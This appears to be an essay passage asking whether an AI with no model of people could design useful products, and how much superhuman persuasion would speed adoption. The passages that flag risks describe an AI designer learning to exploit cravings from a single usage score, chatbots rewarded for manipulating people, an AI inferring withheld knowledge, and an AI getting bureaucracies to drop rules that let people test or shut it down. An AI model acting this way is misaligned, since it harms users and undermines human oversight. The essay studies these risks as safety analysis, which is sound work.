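Nobody can think of every requirement in advance, so engineers also build and test prototypes. To keep an AI from learning about people, testers could give it only measurements. For an inhaler, they might report that users received 70% of the intended dose, but not that one of them found it ugly.

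Garrabrant and Shah agreed that feedback on an AI's results, unlike feedback on its reasoning, can be fairly independent of humans. But how well an inhaler works depends partly on what people do with it.

The testers can limit how much information about people reaches the AI. If 200 people try the inhaler for 30 days, a full record of who used it on which day contains 6,000 yes-or-no answers, or up to 6,000 bits. The average rate of use, rounded to the nearest whole percent, has only 101 possible values and so carries fewer than seven bits. An AI given only the average learns much less about people, but it also learns less about what to fix.

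An AI designer can learn to exploit people even if its only feedback is one number. Suppose it tries many versions of a product and keeps whichever people use most. If it is free to change the ingredients, it may find that adding a little nicotine increases use, without needing to know what a craving is. The testers would have rewarded it for exploiting cravings, much as user feedback rewarded the chatbots in the 2024 experiment for manipulation. The testers should therefore fix the list of permitted ingredients first and limit the number of testing rounds, which also helps to keep the audit independent.

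Test conditions also matter. Hundreds of millions of households cook over smoky fires, and engineers have designed many stoves that burn wood more cleanly. The economists Rema Hanna, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone ran a large randomised trial of one such stove in the Indian state of Odisha, following households for up to four years. In laboratory tests, the stove had reduced indoor smoke and fuel use. In people's homes, it reduced smoke inhalation during the first year but not afterwards. The researchers found no improvement in lung function and no fuel savings.

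The households accepted the stove, but they used it irregularly, didn't maintain it properly, and used it less over time. A very persuasive advocate might have got it into more kitchens, but the same problems would have occurred there. A one-month test of a prototype would probably have missed them.

An AI could have learned from a heat sensor how many hours each stove was in use, but not why the hours fell. The cause might be a cracked wall, a blocked chimney, a pot that doesn't fit, or a cook having to watch two fires at once, and each would need a different fix. Somebody would have to visit the kitchens, ask the cooks, and turn their answers into a new specification. This is slow, but a competent field worker can do it, and the AI needs only the resulting requirement, such as a chimney that stays clear for a year without cleaning.

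### Asking less of the user

The AI could also avoid many questions about behaviour by designing things that require people to do very little. Chlorine is cheap and makes drinking water much safer, but a family that buys a bottle has to remember to use it, measure the dose and wait about half an hour before drinking.

In rural Kenya, Michael Kremer and colleagues tested a chlorine dispenser placed next to the spring or well. People turn a valve, which releases the right dose for the 20-litre container they brought. Carrying the water home mixes in the chlorine and takes up much of the time it needs to work. After some months, about 60% of households with access to a dispenser had chlorine in their water, compared with about 10% of those without.

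The dispenser's design was only part of the reason people used the chlorine. The chlorine was also free, a local promoter encouraged people to use it, and neighbours at the well could see who did. But the physical design required only a few facts about its users: the size of their containers, where they fill them, and how long they take to walk home. An engineer can give an AI all of these as numbers. Somebody still has to refill the dispenser, so the design moves part of the work from thousands of families to one maintenance team, and it fails if that team stops coming.

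Lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, reduces the user's work further. Daily prevention pills work well for people who take them, but users have to decide to take one every day. Lenacapavir requires two clinic visits a year for injections, plus some tablets at the start.

The PURPOSE 1 trial compared lenacapavir with two daily pills among more than 5,000 young women and teenage girls in South Africa and Uganda. None of the 2,134 participants on lenacapavir became infected, compared with 39 of the 2,136 on one pill and 16 of the 1,068 on the other. Tests of drug levels suggested that most participants on the pills weren't taking them regularly.

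Every participant received both pills and injections, one of which was a dummy version. Women who often skipped their pills could have skipped their injections too, yet more than 90% of the injections were given on time. The difference is therefore unlikely to have come from recruiting more conscientious women into one group.

A science-only AI could pursue the same goal without knowing why it mattered. "Keep the drug above this concentration for 26 weeks after one dose" is a problem in chemistry. The AI could infer from this that people would like fewer doses, but not that a woman may be hiding her pills from her boyfriend. People had to discover the problem with daily pills, and they did so through trials in which participants didn't take them.

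The design doesn't remove every barrier. Lenacapavir's US list price is more than $28,000 a year, although manufacturers have agreed to supply generic versions to 120 poorer countries for about $40 a year from 2027. Women also need to hear about the drug and find a clinic that treats them decently.

Making a product effortless can also take choice away from the user. A person can stop taking a pill tomorrow, but can't undo an injection that lasts for six months. A designer told only to minimise what users have to do might put the drug in the water supply, which would medicate everyone without their permission. People have to decide how much choice to leave the user and write that into the specification.

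### A designer with a child's grasp of minds

There may be intermediate options between an AI with no model of people and one with a full model. annxhe, a reader of the Garrabrant and Shah conversation, suggested an AI that can do physical tasks of any complexity but understands people no better than a five-year-old does. In another version, the AI understands people in one culture well and those in another poorly, and its developers prevent it from adapting.

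A young child's understanding of people would be quite useful to the inhaler's designer. Small children know that people dislike bitter tastes, get bored with waiting, and lose things. But a five-year-old's understanding may already be too advanced, because by that age most children understand that somebody else can believe something false, and many have begun to tell lies. Developers would want to withhold this ability. A three-year-old's understanding would be safer, but it might not be much more useful than a list of things people dislike.

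The version with two cultures protects only the people the AI doesn't understand. Ideally, the AI would understand the inhaler's users but not the engineers who supervise it. But engineers also get embarrassed, trust their friends and skim long documents, so an AI with a good model of the users would understand a lot about the engineers too.

Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea. They were writing about whether an AI should pursue human values, where a crude model could be disastrous. Their argument is weaker for an inhaler, because a crude model of people might only make the inhaler ugly.

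The limit is hard to keep in place in practice. annxhe proposed that one could show an agent's abilities are bounded if a more powerful agent can simulate it but it can't simulate the more powerful agent. That would describe the limit without enforcing it. An AI that is very good at finding patterns might work out what was left out from a few thousand test results, and the models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments could use withheld knowledge once someone put it in the prompt. For now, a written list of facts about users is probably safer than a small model of their minds, because engineers can read the list.

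### Help that nobody asked for

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, found that offering people help before they ask for it can put them off. The tuberculosis inhaler could have this effect if it detected a missed dose and offered advice unasked. A designer with a child's view of people might not foresee this, and might assume that people will like a product more if it offers more help.

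The researchers asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help, and others read that it had offered help unprompted. Two more groups read the same scenarios with a colleague called Taylor in place of ChatGPT. Everyone then rated how much the help made them doubt their own competence, which the researchers call self-threat.

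| Helper | Average self-threat when they asked | Average self-threat when they hadn't asked |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

People found help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, whether it came from ChatGPT or Taylor. Even when they had asked, they found ChatGPT more threatening than Taylor. On average, they rated their likelihood of using ChatGPT in future at 66 if they had asked for help and 57 if they hadn't.

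In a second experiment, with 571 workers, having the AI ask permission first made no clear difference. Self-threat averaged 2.93 when an AI add-on for PowerPoint offered help and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it produced a draft without asking. It averaged 2.47 when people had requested the help.

These effects are small. In the second experiment, the type of help explained only about 2% of the variation in self-threat. The participants were also reacting to imaginary scenarios and predicting their own behaviour, the kind of evidence that made Exubera look more promising than it was. People might get used to an assistant that speaks first, or come to rely on it. Someone preparing a presentation also has professional pride at stake, which someone using an inhaler may not.

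A designer with no model of minds would be unlikely to guess that unrequested help can hurt a user's pride, but people can easily give it a rule that accounts for this. Harari and Amir suggest letting users choose how much initiative a system takes, and postpone or undo what it does. An engineer could specify an inhaler that sends no messages until its owner switches them on. The AI could follow that rule without understanding why it matters to users.

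### When can engineering replace persuasion?

Better engineering helps when people refuse a product because of one of its features. The leather cutters in Sialkot resisted the new die because it slowed them down. If the designers had known that most cutters were paid by the piece, they could have required the new die to be at least as fast as the old one. The cutters might then have adopted it without a bonus or an explanation. Nobody knows whether such a die is possible, but a science-only AI should be good at looking for one.

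A rough test of whether better design could win someone over is to ask whether they would accept a version that was free, painless and instant. A parent who can't take three mornings off work for vaccinations would accept it, but a parent who objects to vaccination on principle would refuse however much an AI improved the vaccine. Better engineering can even create opponents, such as a company that rents out refrigerated lorries and would lose business if the vaccine no longer had to be kept cold.

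Solving the engineering problems also changes the work left for persuaders. Suppose 1,000 parents have refused a vaccine that takes three painful injections. Of these, 700 refused because of the pain or the repeated visits, and the other 300 because they distrust the ministry or object on principle. A nurse who talks to all of them might persuade half of the first group and a tenth of the second, or 350 + 30 = 380 parents (38%).

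Now the AI produces a vaccine that takes one painless dose. At best, all 700 accept it without a conversation, and the nurse talks only to the remaining 300. She persuades 30 of them, as before. The number who accept rises from 380 to 730, but her success rate drops from 38% to 10%. A ministry that looked only at her success rate might conclude that it needed a far better persuader, even though it now needs much less persuasion.

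## How much time would better persuasion save?

Even a vaccine that nearly everyone wants can take years to reach them, because winning people over is only part of the work. The time from first idea to wide use has three parts:

- science, which means finding and designing something that works;
- social work, which means winning support, drafting, negotiating and anything else that skill with people can shorten;
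- the rest, which includes trials, construction, training and legal waiting periods.

Suppose a science-only AI makes the science s times as fast, and better social skill makes the social work r times as fast. Then

new time = science/s + social/r + rest

Two hypothetical cases would each take 15 years today, including 5 years of science. In both, AI makes the science 100 times as fast, which cuts it to 0.05 years, or about 18 days. Of the other 10 years, social work such as persuasion and coordination takes 3 in the first case and 7 in the second.

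| Speed of the social work | Total with 3 years social, 7 rest | Total with 7 years social, 3 rest |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.05 years | 10.05 years |
| Twice as fast | 8.55 years | 6.55 years |
| Four times as fast | 7.80 years | 4.80 years |
| 100 times as fast | 7.08 years | 3.12 years |

The value of superhuman social skill therefore depends on how much of the delay is social. Making the social part 100 times as fast, rather than twice as fast, saves about a year and a half when the social share is smaller and nearly three and a half years when it is larger.

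In both cases, the early improvements save the most time. Doubling the speed of the social work saves half the time it takes, and quadrupling the speed saves three-quarters. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part takes. If ordinary assistants made the social work four times as fast, superhuman ones could save at most another nine months in the first case and 21 months in the second.

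The bottom row of the table, which cuts three years of social work to 11 days, is also hard to believe. A union that votes at its annual conference won't vote sooner because someone makes a brilliant case, and a parliament may not be sitting. Some of the time counted as social work is spent waiting, so it should be counted with the time that better persuasion wouldn't shorten.

The formula also assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. Suppose the rest, which takes 7 years in the first case, consists of 4 years of trials and then 3 years of building a factory. If a fund promises to pay for the factory even if the vaccine fails, the manufacturer can build it during the trials. The total falls to 0.05 + 3 + 4 = 7.05 years even though the social work is no faster, which is slightly better than making the social work 100 times as fast. To make this promise, the fund needs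 money and a competent lawyer, and it might lose the money.

### A malaria vaccine and a power line

Real projects are harder to divide this way. RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended for wide use, dates from 1987. The next 22 years mixed laboratory work with smaller trials. Its final large trial ran from May 2009 to January 2014, and in January 2024 Cameroon became the first country outside the pilot programmes to give it routinely.

 

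Routine use in Cameroon began 14.7 years after the final trial started. The table assigns each stage to a group by judgement.

| Stage of the malaria vaccine | Years | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Final trial, 2009–2014 | 4.7 | The rest |
| Analysis and European review, 2014–2015 | 1.5 | The rest |
| Arranging pilot programmes, 2015–2019 | 3.7 | Mostly social |
| Running the pilots, 2019–2021 | 2.5 | The rest |
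| From WHO recommendation to routine use, 2021–2024 | 2.3 | Partly social |

While arranging the pilots, the WHO and its partners had to raise money and agree plans with Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. The last stage also included funding decisions, but doses were scarce, and better negotiation could not have increased production immediately. Persuasion and coordination therefore took somewhere between 3.7 and 6 years. Doing this work twice as fast would have saved about two to three years, and doing it 100 times as fast would have saved roughly another two to three.

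A sufficiently persuasive advocate might also have talked the WHO out of the pilots. The WHO wanted them partly because the trial had found signs of possible safety problems, including more cases of meningitis among vaccinated children. The pilots didn't confirm those problems, so in hindsight children went without a useful vaccine while officials checked. But nobody knew in 2015 how the pilots would turn out, and someone able to talk officials out of this check could also talk them out of one that would have caught a dangerous vaccine.

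The SunZia power line, which carries electricity from New Mexico to Arizona, needed hardly any new science but took about 15 years to get from application to construction. Its developers applied to the US government for a route across public land in 2008 and got approval in January 2015. New Mexico's regulator rejected the proposed location in 2018, and the developers later changed part of the route, partly to avoid a military missile range. The government approved the new route in May 2023, and construction began that September, with completion planned for 2026.

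The developers spent 15 years getting permission for about three years of building. If all 15 years count as legal waiting, better social skills save no time and the total stays at 18 years. If they all count as social work, doing that work twice as fast cuts the total to 10.5 years, and doing it 100 times as fast cuts it to just over three. The actual saving is somewhere between these two cases, because officials had to study wildlife and archaeological sites as well as settle disagreements.

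### Is a legal waiting period fixed?

Skill in persuasion and coordination can sometimes shorten legal waiting periods too, because legislatures can change them and passing a law takes those skills. In 2023, for example, the US Congress set a general two-year limit on preparing the most detailed kind of federal environmental study, though agencies can extend it. Biological delays, such as the time a child's immune system takes to respond, can't be shortened this way.

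Suppose two of the seven years in the first invented case are a compulsory wait. A law abolishing that wait would cut the total from 10.05 years to 8.05, which saves more time than doubling the speed of all the other social work would. The law would also help later projects. But passing it takes time too, and if the campaign lasts three years, the first project gains nothing.

The wait may also be useful, because people need time to read a proposal and object. Those who don't get a hearing may sue later. Opponents of Golden Rice complained that the regulator hadn't heard them, and their lawsuit has now lasted about as long as it took to get the permits.

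Covid vaccines show how much time can be saved when people agree to move quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech began their final-stage trial in July 2020, and Britain authorised the vaccine that December. Governments had ordered doses before the results came in, companies overlapped stages normally run one after another, and infections were so common that the trial quickly collected enough cases. The cooperation didn't require superhuman persuasion, since the pandemic had given people an urgent reason to agree. A tuberculosis vaccine couldn't be developed as fast even with the same political support, because the disease can take years to develop after infection and researchers have to wait longer for cases.

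### Do institutions set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would be much better than trained people at persuasion. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also argued that new technologies spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They expect AI's main economic effects to take decades, even if the technology improves very quickly.

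The main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who simply electrified their existing plants gained little. The large gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. They discovered what worked through experiments in many industries.

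A superhuman persuader in 1890 could have sold more electric motors, but the buyers still wouldn't have known how to lay out their factories. Much of the delay in adopting electric power was time spent learning, which the formula includes partly under science and partly under the rest. A science-only AI might have helped with the layout, but it would have struggled with the new ways of managing people.

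Some caution about new technology is also sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the problem. Better persuasion would have put this tool into more hospitals sooner.

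In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished between kinds of delay. They wrote that users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while solving coordination problems and reforming institutions is much less certain. Their example was air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the enormous cost. A delay like that could end with one political deal or last another 30 years, so the average delay in past projects would be a poor guide to how much time a better negotiator could save.

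Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about the spread of AI itself, so it applies only partly to a vaccine. A clinic has to change how it works to make good use of an AI assistant, but it can give an AI-designed vaccine much like any other. But the limits on testing apply to both. Narayanan and Kapoor note that societies probably won't allow a rapid increase in experiments on people, including drug trials.

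### Could an advanced AI clear its own path?

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable AI could remove the obstacles itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals took years to buy and install sepsis tools, but doctors began using ChatGPT without waiting for permission. In one study the reply cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

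Narayanan and Kapoor read such figures differently. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. These numbers are old, and use has probably grown. The vaccine faces a larger difficulty because, unlike a chatbot, it isn't already available to an eager doctor, who can't prescribe it until a factory makes it.

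AI Futures Project also expects AI companies with superintelligent systems to overcome other obstacles by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". It concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories, but thinks companies could overcome them with AI's intellectual and bureaucratic help.

If this is right, the time savings could be far larger than the formula gives, because the AI would shorten the other work as well as the social work. But an AI that can get a bureaucracy to drop its rules is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared. Some of those rules might let people test the AI's inventions or shut it down. Saving those years would mean giving up the restriction that was supposed to make the science-only AI safe.

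The two sides haven't moved much closer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) repeated in November that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. It attributes the opposite view to many AI company heads, who predict a century of progress within a few years. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

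### What the 2026 reviews found

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews this dispute for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review, and people directed and checked the drafting. The review separates the speed of adoption from the speed of AI progress, so someone can expect extremely capable AI soon and still expect the economy to change slowly.

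Sarma and colleagues call the evidence mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but research in Denmark found little effect on the labour market through early 2024. Either side can explain both facts. Electricity also had little measurable effect at first, and people who expect rapid change say that today's AI can't show what a much more capable system would do. Sarma and colleagues think settling the question may require watching such a system run into real barriers, or a better theory of what it would take to overcome them.

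The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found experts divided over whether the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for will close quickly. Kapoor helped to write it and Narayanan advised on it, but it doesn't take their side. It reports that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, and that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors.

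The report doesn't break down those three to five years among the three tasks, and the time better persuasion could save depends heavily on that split. If a four-year delay includes one year of negotiation, even perfect social skill saves only a year. If it includes three years of negotiation, negotiating twice as fast saves a year and a half.

People's impressions can't fill this gap. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge the time they save. To find out how much time a better negotiator would save, a health ministry should record when each application, contract and vote begins and ends, and what everyone was waiting for in between.
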